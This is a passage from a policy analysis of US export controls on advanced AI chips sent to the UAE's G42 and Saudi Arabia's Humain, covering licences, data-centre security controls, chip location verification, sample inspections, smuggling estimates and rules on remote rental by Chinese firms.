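| Main US leverage | G42's permission expires in April 2027 | BIS can refuse each new licence or attach conditions |

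Although the UAE has offered more evidence of compliance, BIS now has greater formal control over chips bound for Saudi Arabia. It can attach conditions to each Saudi licence, but it gave up that power over G42's new shipments until at least April 2027.

American leverage over Humain is also strong because the company has yet to obtain most of the chips it needs. At 2 to 3.1 kilowatts a chip, its target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 would take about 970,000 to 1.5 million chips. The 35,000 it can buy under the 2025 authorisation are at most 4 per cent of that, so a serious breach would put nearly the whole plan at risk.

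Saudi Arabia's reliance on one main company, Humain, also makes checks easier. An inspector in the UAE may have to match records from several companies to trace a chip and its users, while Humain could answer most of those questions for its own cloud. But no American company shares responsibility for the answers. One of Humain's first customers was the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses its cloud for business registration, among other things. An inspector who needed official records of who owned another Humain customer might have to get them from the ministry.

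More American operators may come. AWS was planning to launch its own Saudi cloud in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). AWS would answer to BIS for any licensed chips it ran there, much as Microsoft does in the UAE.

### Has Riyadh sought the same treatment?

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to enter group A:5. According to Just Security, Saudi Arabia and Israel would probably ask for similar terms, and Washington probably could not favour the UAE over them for long. No formal Saudi request seems to have become public.

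Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute memo and now works at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to get ready for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Humain was also reportedly seeking investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build more data centres. Amin wants to list the company's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

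Humain also has financial reasons to seek outside money, since PIF wants its companies to rely on it less. A New York listing would help somewhat with verification, because Humain would have to publish audited accounts. But auditors examine revenue and assets and would not normally investigate who is behind each cloud customer.

The Aramco purchase, two months after Soliman's comments, took Humain in a different direction, because the new money came from another state company and PIF kept control. If Washington asked for American ownership, as it appears to have done with G42, PIF and Aramco would have to sell much of what they had just reorganised.

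### Security evidence or diplomacy?

The November 2025 approvals are the best available test of whether companies that provide stronger evidence get better terms. G42 and Humain were approved for the same number of chips on the same day. By then G42 had scrapped its Chinese hardware, accepted Microsoft's audits, let the CIA examine it and built a control system that BIS had approved. Humain was six months old, and its known guarantees came from its chief executive.

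Security considerations could reasonably explain the decisions. Both approvals were small and conditional, so BIS may have found the evidence sufficient in each case, and it may have imposed stricter secret terms on Humain. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, raises the possibility that the United States kept both allotments small to preserve its leverage.

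Even so, giving such different companies identical numbers looks more like an attempt to treat two partners equally. The Saudi approval also came during a visit in which the crown prince raised his investment pledge to almost $1 trillion and agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks, and President Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters. The crown prince said his country would spend $50 billion on chips in the short term. Epoch AI estimates that 100 megawatts of data centre capacity costs $3.8 billion, so $50 billion would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts of complete data centres, or 13 times what the authorised chips would fill.

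Security concerns slowed the deals. AGSI attributes the lack of progress between May and November 2025 partly to China's role in the region and resistance inside the US government. Microsoft's president said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" to get its licences for the UAE, The Edge Singapore reported.

The two countries' terms diverged in July 2026. The UAE's longer record of cooperation may have helped it, and BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion. But BIS also cited the war, the defence partnership, the UAE's position as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. These other reasons do not make it easier to find out who is using a chip in Abu Dhabi.

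On the public evidence, security concerns affected how soon each country got its first chips, while diplomacy better explains how generous the terms became, though the secret licence conditions could change that judgement. Good relations with Washington did not guarantee the same reward. Saudi Arabia had made a comparable investment pledge and become a major non-NATO ally, but in the month the UAE entered group A:5, Saudi Arabia got a civil nuclear agreement instead, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026) reported.

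## How is the use of chips checked inside a Gulf data centre?

The company that runs a Gulf data centre keeps almost all the evidence of who uses the chips there. In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to give American officials a continuous view of where its chips are and who is using them, but there is little public evidence that the plan's new parts are running.

### From shipment to retirement

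Each stage of a chip's life produces records. G42 has published only an outline of its procedures, so some entries in this table are based on normal industry practice.

| Stage | Record | Who keeps it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and built-in cryptographic key | Nvidia | BIS, by asking Nvidia |
| Shipment | Quantity, value, buyer and destination | The seller | BIS, through export filings or by asking the seller |
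| Delivery and installation | Serial numbers and rack positions | The data centre's operator | An inspector, during a visit |
| Staff access | Background checks, door entries and logins | The operator | Auditors the operator hires |
| Customer approval | The customer's identity, owners and plans | The cloud provider | BIS, if a licence condition requires it |
| Use | Logins, power use and network traffic | The cloud provider | BIS, if a licence condition requires it |
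| Retirement | Resale, return or destruction | The chip's owner | BIS, if a resale needs a licence |

Washington can most easily get the records made early in a chip's supply chain. Nvidia gives each chip a serial number, and its recent data-centre chips also contain a secret key that a buyer can't easily copy or change. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so an inspector may need records from both Nvidia and the server maker to learn which customer received a particular chip.

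When a server leaves the United States, the seller normally reports the shipment in the Automated Export System, a government database. Under the July 2026 Federal Register notice, exporters must still file these reports for goods sent to the UAE under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, just as they would under a licence. Exporters must also keep their own records, normally for five years. But server makers assemble many of their machines in Taiwan, and the database has no record of a server shipped directly from there to Abu Dhabi, so BIS would have to ask the seller about it.

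Once the servers arrive, the operator's inventory becomes the main record. It changes constantly, because chips fail and staff swap them for spares or send them back for repair. An inspector who relies on last year's delivery list will find gaps with innocent explanations, and the operator will supply the evidence for those explanations.

The published descriptions of G42's controls do not cover how it retires chips. The American rules that require a BIS licence for transfers within the UAE also apply to used chips. But transfers to Emirati government agencies need no licence, so G42 could pass its old chips to a ministry without telling BIS.

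### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its licensed American chips inside what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of physical, personnel and computer controls. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. According to Bloomberg Law, the State Department called the RTE "already operational" after the two governments' working group met in March 2026. The department also praised G42's progress in building it in the same statement, so some parts may be unfinished.

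Work on compliance began before G42 had many chips to protect. Core42 announced its first deployment of Nvidia's H100 chips in the UAE in October 2024. Talal Al Kaissi, then a Core42 executive, said the company had "invested heavily" in a compliant environment over the previous eight to twelve months, according to The National's *Nvidia H100 chip will help UAE tech sector* (2024).

The most detailed press account of the controls is Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centres. It keeps the AI servers physically separate from the cameras, cooling and other building systems, to stop a hacker who breaks into a badly protected cooling controller from using it to reach the servers. The servers use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. Semafor describes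 it as military-level, but many ordinary commercial products also meet it.

G42 also draws on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the American standards agency. It covers who may log in, how to screen staff, and how to stop anyone from altering the logs, among other things. G42 told the CSIS scholars who visited in 2024 that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 of these measures. The full catalogue has around a thousand, counting optional enhancements, so the number alone is weak evidence of how secure the sites are. In its 2026 description, G42 says only that its controls are aligned with the catalogue's principles, which is a weaker claim than saying they have passed an independent assessment against it.

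G42 looked for weaknesses in its defences by hiring contractors, who also work for the US Department of Defense, to attack them, as Semafor first reported in 2024. This is a serious test and better evidence than a written policy. But G42 chose and paid the testers, and neither it nor they have published the results. Without access to those results, BIS would be relying on G42's assurance.

#### Customers

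Know-your-customer checks are the main protection against a barred user who rents chips openly. G42 looks especially closely at customers who train the most advanced models, according to documents it showed the CSIS scholars. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule but has applied many of its customer checks case by case, through individual deals.

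Core42's sales methods make the checks harder. It sells through resellers in several countries and has launched a platform that gives customers instant access, according to Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation*. Some of these sales may involve chips outside the UAE or outside the RTE. When a customer buys through a reseller, Core42 may have to rely on the reseller's checks. Instant access leaves little time to investigate who owns a new customer.

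G42 also has a commercial reason to loosen the checks, and the July 2026 rule does not prevent it from doing so. A G42 executive told the CSIS scholars that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. The complaint suggests that the controls were real and expensive.

#### Monitoring large training runs

G42's monitoring systems measure activity throughout its data centres. According to Semafor, they could show changes in computing load that suggest a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

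An operator can usually tell from power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data, whether a customer is training a large model or running one to answer the public's questions. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them as they share results. A model serving the public produces a load that rises and falls during the day, and its chips mostly work in smaller groups.

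Small jobs are harder to spot, because a customer that adapts an existing model on a few dozen chips for a weekend looks much like any other business customer. Alerts also go to G42 first, and neither Semafor nor G42 mentions any duty to pass them to BIS.

#### Security against whom?

G42 designed some of this security to keep out foreign governments, including the American government. Semafor traces this design to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that can require companies such as Microsoft to hand over customers' data even when they store it abroad. The UAE saw the law as a threat to its sovereignty.

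G42 executives told CSIS scholars that Core42's software, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, encrypts all the data, so a foreign government that used its own laws to demand the data could obtain it but not read it.

That is a sensible way to protect Emirati medical records, but it limits what an American inspector could learn. BIS could see that a customer used 500 chips for three weeks, but not whether it was designing drugs or missiles. The inspector would have to judge the job by its size and the customer's name, both taken from the operator's records.

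### What the visitors saw in 2024

Four researchers, two of them from institutes other than CSIS, wrote the CSIS paper. In October 2024 they toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. At 2 kilowatts a chip, a site of that size could power about 10,000 AI chips.

The data centre had controls against hackers, break-ins and dishonest staff, including some from the NIST catalogue and some that American export licences required. The visitors thought the controls looked consistent with typical industry practice and found G42's account plausible.

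They also wrote that they could not fully verify G42's claims about its wider security, because they had seen lists of controls but not the technical details. A listed control can still be badly set up. For example, a policy may require staff to review the access logs, but a visitor cannot tell whether anyone reads them.

The paper also questioned whether normal commercial security would be enough. Companies design it mostly to stop criminals and protect privacy, but a Chinese intelligence agency would have more money and patience than criminals, and perhaps someone on the inside. The paper cited an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting the weights of advanced models would take much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers had anywhere, including in the United States. The paper also questioned whether existing security frameworks did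 enough to monitor how customers used the chips.

The visit is good evidence that at least one Emirati site had ordinary, professional security in 2024, but weak evidence about G42's own chips in 2026, because Microsoft was using the site and the hosts knew the visitors were coming. Humain has not published a comparable account of any site in Saudi Arabia.

### G42's February 2026 plan

G42 announced what it called an Assurance Compute Framework in February 2026. It has three main parts, which would add to the RTE.

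The plan's location checks would confirm where each regulated chip is and who physically controls it. A "common operating picture" would combine continuous information about the chips' location, control and authorised use. G42 would also use cryptography to track how much work the chips do and what that work is for.

The announcement describes only the RTE as already existing. The other measures are plans. G42 "intends to deploy" the cryptographic tracking, for example, and intends "to develop and implement" the framework as a whole.

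Official descriptions of the common operating picture conflict, so its status is particularly unclear. In November 2025 G42 said that its chip licences built on a common operating picture that the two countries had already developed, though it may have meant only a shared understanding. Three months later it promised to establish one. The State Department's statement on the March 2026 meeting said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea. But the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* says in the present tense that the system gives American partners continuous, verifiable visibility. The State Department's wording is the safer guide, since the department would probably be one of the system's users and had no obvious reason to understate progress. G42 may have finished the system since then.

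Nobody has explained publicly what the system would show or who would see it. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live screen at BIS to a quarterly meeting. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, went further, telling Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. The pilot is voluntary, so G42 could presumably change or drop it.

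The cryptographic tracking could make G42's records much harder to falsify. The company has not published a design, but in a common method, the hardware signs each log entry with a secret key and includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later deletes or changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. An inspector with a copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect the change without having watched the data centre all year.

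But the method protects the log's entries without checking whether they are true. If a customer in Singapore is secretly acting for a company in Shenzhen, the system will preserve the Singaporean name. The system also covers only the chips connected to it, so the inspector still needs an independent count of the hardware.

### How signal delay can show where a chip is

The location checks could use a simple physical limit, which is that no signal travels faster than light. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

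maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, or about 13 milliseconds over a direct radio link.

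A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Leaving another computer in Abu Dhabi to reply in the missing chip's place would also fail, unless the smuggler had extracted the chip's key.

The test, which times a chip's replies, is much better at showing that a chip is nearby than at showing that it has been moved. A slow reply might come from a congested network, and a chip that does not reply might be broken, switched off or buried under a bombed building, so someone would have to inspect the site to find out.

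Cables rarely run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Both delay the reply, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expected the method to identify the country a chip is in. That is precise enough to show that a chip in Abu Dhabi isn't in China, but the area within 200 kilometres of the city also includes Dubai and part of Oman. The method can't show which building a chip is in, or whether G42 has passed it to another Emirati company. More reference servers would narrow the area somewhat.

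BIS or an independent body also has to run the reference server for the results to count as verification. If G42 ran the server and sent BIS the results, BIS would be relying on another assurance from the company.

#### Nvidia's tool

Nvidia already sells to thousands of data centres and could run such a system more easily than BIS. In December 2025 Nvidia described new software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that customers install to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia first presented the software mainly as a management tool.

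On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use software to prove where their chips are. The software combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). For comparison, the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000. Nvidia is also appointing a head of compliance who will report to its chief executive and board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

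Core42 and Humain both seem to be the sort of company Nvidia's requirement is meant for. If Nvidia applies it to them, an American company will have regular evidence of where their chips are, which is more than the July 2026 rule requires of G42. But Nvidia would not be a neutral checker, because it earns money from every chip it sells to the Gulf. The requirement is also its own policy, so it could make exceptions for a large customer.

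The customer also installs the software on its own machines and might tamper with it. A signature made inside the chip is much harder to fake than a report from the customer's server, so the software provides stronger evidence the more it relies on such signatures. Nvidia has not published error rates or the results of an independent attack on the system.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks compulsory. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Starting 180 days after the bill became law, advanced chips would need a way to verify their location before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). The transfer rule could apply to some retired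 chips when their owners sell them.

The bill does much less to check how chips are used. It would give the Commerce Department a year to study further measures, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is doing). The department could then require some of them within another two years. Even if the bill passed in December 2026, any requirement to check workloads would probably not apply until about the end of 2029, by which time G42 could have received another three years' worth of chips.

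The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version, and in July sources expected the Senate to include the bill in its annual defence legislation, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Four months later, it was still one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

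According to the same article, the draft law would accept inspections of the building, statements by the company or signals from the chip as evidence. If a statement by the company is enough, G42 could comply by repeating in writing what it already promises. The law would then add a penalty for lying but no new way to detect a lie.

The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Nvidia's November requirement weakens the industry's objection, since a company would be unlikely to impose an infeasible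 system on its customers.

Security is a better objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a built-in location function could give hackers a new way into the chips. The risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would create a bigger risk, because anyone who gained control of the licensing system could shut down data centres around the world.

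CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that an earlier draft of the bill did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone broke into the protected part of the processor that stores its secrets, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. Physical inspections would be the obvious backup.

### What BIS can inspect

BIS has two main on-site checks. Its officers can visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. A licence application usually prompts the earlier visit, but G42 no longer needs a licence. Officers can still visit after delivery, but they have no police powers in the UAE and need the cooperation of the Emirati authorities.

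The July 2026 notice does not give the number of AI data centres that BIS's export control officer in the UAE has visited. The officer is responsible for all sensitive American goods that pass through one of the world's busiest trading hubs, such as aircraft parts, drones and laboratory equipment, so chips can take up only some of the officer's time. Kessler put the number of BIS enforcement staff abroad at 25, so the agency has few others to send.

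Transformer says the "extremely constrained" resources of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have made it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. TechSpot reports that BIS has no information about where exported chips are. This overlooks shipping records, although these show only where the chips were supposed to go.

#### Checking a sample

Even a small team can check a large data centre if it chooses chips at random. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 received permission in November 2025 to buy 35,000 chips. If 1 per cent of these, or 350, were missing, each chip chosen would have a 99 per cent chance of being present. The chance that a sample of *n* chips includes no missing ones is about 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is just under 5 per cent for 300 chips. An inspector who checked 300 chips would therefore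 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Smaller losses take much more work to find. If only 35 chips are missing, or 0.1 per cent, the same calculation gives a sample of about 3,000. The exact figure is nearer 2,900, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. If only one chip is missing, the inspector would have to check 33,250, or 95 per cent of all the chips, to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

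| Missing from 35,000 | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap | Time at five minutes a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 350 chips (1 per cent) | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 35 chips (0.1 per cent) | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 chip | 33,250 | about 2,800 hours |

At an assumed five minutes a chip, one officer could do the first check in about three working days, while the second would take more than six weeks. Nvidia's largest servers hold 72 chips in a rack, so 35,000 chips fill nearly 500 racks, and a random sample of 300 would be spread over more than 200 of them. If the officer can verify the chips' identities electronically, he or she may not have to open the racks at all.

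The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends on the percentage missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. A sample of 300 would detect a 1 per cent loss even from the full 5-gigawatt campus, but that loss would be 25,000 chips. To detect a loss of 350 chips there, the inspector would need to check about 21,000.

Checking a sample of chips against a list works only if the inspector controls the process. The list has to come from Nvidia and the sellers, since an operator could leave missing chips off its own. The inspector has to choose the sample and give little notice. If the chips are in several buildings, the operator must not be able to move them from one to another between visits. A cheating operator then can't prepare for the check, because any chip might be chosen.

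Inspecting a sample of the chips can reveal that some are missing, but not who has been using the rest. A chip that a Chinese company rented last month would still be in its rack with the right serial number, so all 35,000 chips could pass inspection even if a barred customer were using every one of them.

An inspector could sample use instead, by picking chips and times at random and checking who was using each chip then. If barred users had 1 per cent of the computing time, and the inspector could always recognise them, about 300 picks would again be enough. In practice, the inspector would get a customer's name from the operator's records, and that name may belong to a front company. An inspector who could recognise only one front in ten would need about 3,000 picks, and would have to investigate the customer properly each time. No sample would be large enough if the operator had falsified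 the records or if nobody could recognise the fronts.

A tip from an employee could reveal misuse that the records don't show. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. An engineer in Abu Dhabi might know that a customer is not who it claims to be, but reporting it would mean informing a foreign government about a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

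## How could Chinese users still get the computing power, and what does the record show?

Nobody has publicly documented a large diversion from a licensed data centre in the Gulf. Elsewhere, smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand advanced chips into China, often through Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also usually rent chips abroad without breaking American law. The Gulf's record is short because few licensed chips had reached the region before 2026. It contains little information about remote use because the operators keep most of the evidence.

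### How many chips smugglers have moved

In an influential early estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling was to be expected because China had a long history of smuggling American technology with few penalties, and Nvidia's chips were faster, more plentiful and easier to program than those sold legally there.

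Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the AI computing power in China.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter, as cited by Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
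| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch makes the estimate in two ways and combines the results. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It then raises the figure to account for undetected smuggling.

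A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the share of smuggling assumed to come to light. Counting half the chips in the least certain large case, three-quarters of those in the largest case and all of those in the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80 per cent of that is accurate, about 150,000 remain. Epoch's central assumption, that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, then implies a true total of about 600,000. If only a tenth comes to light, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80 per cent does, it is 190,000. Epoch's full simulation gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

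The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch estimates that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and multiplies that by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gives a higher figure of 700,000. The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on some of the same press investigations.

More recently, *No Red Flags*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts a chip, that is about 750,000 chips. Epoch's central estimate was 466,000 physical chips by the end of 2025, so the two figures are compatible if smuggling continued through 2026.

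Some advanced chips in China are there legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre therefore does not by itself prove diversion.

### The prosecutions

In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. According to the indictment, that company could not store or use most of what it ordered. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China, as Epoch AI notes, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived there.

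This is one of several recent cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving companies that appeared legitimate and goods that passed through Southeast Asia. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of the owner of a Californian technology company. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, these would hold about 1,040 chips. Most of these allegations have not yet been tested in court.

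Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is the closest case to the Gulf's situation. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the gap of 50,000, and Epoch allows that none of those chips may have gone to China. Still, the case shows that a company can run real data centres with real customers and leave outsiders unsure where more than a third of its chips are.

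Being based in the United States is not a complete safeguard either. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based there had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). So even if G42 becomes a US company, BIS will still need to know who is using G42's chips.

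### What the Gulf's clean record can prove

No Gulf data centre appears by name in Epoch's list of cases. In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The omission of the Gulf is weak evidence that the risk there is lower, because Saudi Arabia and most buyers in the UAE already needed licences.

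There are better reasons to doubt that G42 and Humain would smuggle chips. Each would risk its future supply by doing so. The front companies in the smuggling cases could disappear after a few shipments, but G42 can't easily abandon a 5-gigawatt campus.

Smaller trading companies have less to lose. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from a Washington think tank, describes the UAE's history as a place to evade sanctions and export controls, especially through Iranian shadow banking. Biden administration officials complained that the UAE let Russia avoid sanctions, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Neither account involves AI chips, but they suggest that an inspector looking for smuggled servers in the UAE should pay as much attention to obscure importers as to G42.

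A lack of reported violations is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed a violation. Suppose an observer initially put the chance of a large diversion from a Gulf data centre at 20 per cent. If such a diversion had a 25 per cent chance of becoming public, the absence of any report would lower the estimate only to about 16 per cent. If the chance of exposure were 80 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. Epoch's detection rates describe smuggling worldwide, so they are only a rough guide to the Gulf.

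Investigations can also stay secret for a long time. BIS stopped shipments to the company at the centre of the Supermicro case long before the public heard of the allegations. The first chips under the 2025 US–UAE agreement arrived only in May 2026, so an investigation into them could easily still be secret. Humain's Nvidia cloud was running a few hundred chips that September. Microsoft's Emirati data centres have a longer record, but the licences it received under Biden covered the equivalent of only about 7,000 H100s.

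### What the law says about renting

A Chinese company that rents chips in the Gulf does not need to smuggle them. Before November 2026, its foreign subsidiary needed a licence to receive an advanced chip, but usually did not need one to use someone else's chip over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the restriction on receiving chips still applied after enforcement of the Diffusion Rule ended. The concern, Quartz (2026) reported, was that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia might have acquired high-end processors.

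The guidance changed little for chips already in place. BIS told operators of genuine data centres that it did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips. It also did not change the rules on renting out computing power, so a Gulf operator could still lawfully serve a Chinese customer if its licence and contracts allowed it.

In May 2025 BIS warned foreign companies against training AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS could put a company that did so on the Entity List even if it had broken no export rule. Export licences could set stricter limits, as Microsoft's 2024 licence reportedly did.

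The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large rentals of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 40,000, so the threshold is about 300 such chips.

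According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold covers a single data centre or a group of linked data centres that share work. This could matter in the UAE if officials replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country.

| What a Chinese-headquartered company might do in the Gulf | American rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy advanced chips through a local subsidiary | The seller needs a licence, as it has since November 2023 |
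| Rent more than 12 million TPP | The exporter or data centre needs a licence |
| Rent less than 12 million TPP | The November rule requires no licence, but an export licence or private contract may forbid it |
| Rent chips to run a commercial recommender system | The November rule requires no licence |
| Have a model trained for military intelligence | BIS may blacklist the company that trains it |

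Recommender systems choose which products or videos to show each user, and BIS decided that they did not pose the same threat. The exemption complicates verification. ByteDance, for example, uses such systems in TikTok but also develops general AI models, so an inspector would have to establish what the company was doing with its rented chips as well as how many it had.

BIS also requires exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. It can act against countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by lowering their export-control status or imposing new licence requirements. The UAE could lose the status it gained in July, which gives its government a reason to police its companies.

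Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences or face future restrictions. BIS evidently expects to find some, but none in the Gulf has publicly said it is one. It also remains unclear where Humain's Chinese-built language model was trained.

### Why Congress still wants a remote-access law

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. BIS doesn't yet have that explicit power, so it wrote the new rule to regulate the chips themselves. If a data centre switches to serving large Chinese customers, the rule treats this as a change in the chips' use that needs a licence, even if the data centre's owner had no part in the original sale.

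The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese remote access "contestable". A statute would give the bureau a firmer legal basis and let it issue licences and impose penalties for remote access itself.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The Senate's version covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Senator McCormick's office (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. The Commerce Department could require a licence if it judged the access a risk to national security.

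*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the AI think tank IAPS, supports closing the gap but calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. It could leave out some ways of selling the same computing power. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the legislation to come.

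### A training run with no chip missing

A worked example shows how much a remote user could gain. Suppose a Chinese company, using another company's name, rents chips in Abu Dhabi that can each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and needs 10²⁶ operations:

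number of chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 12,900

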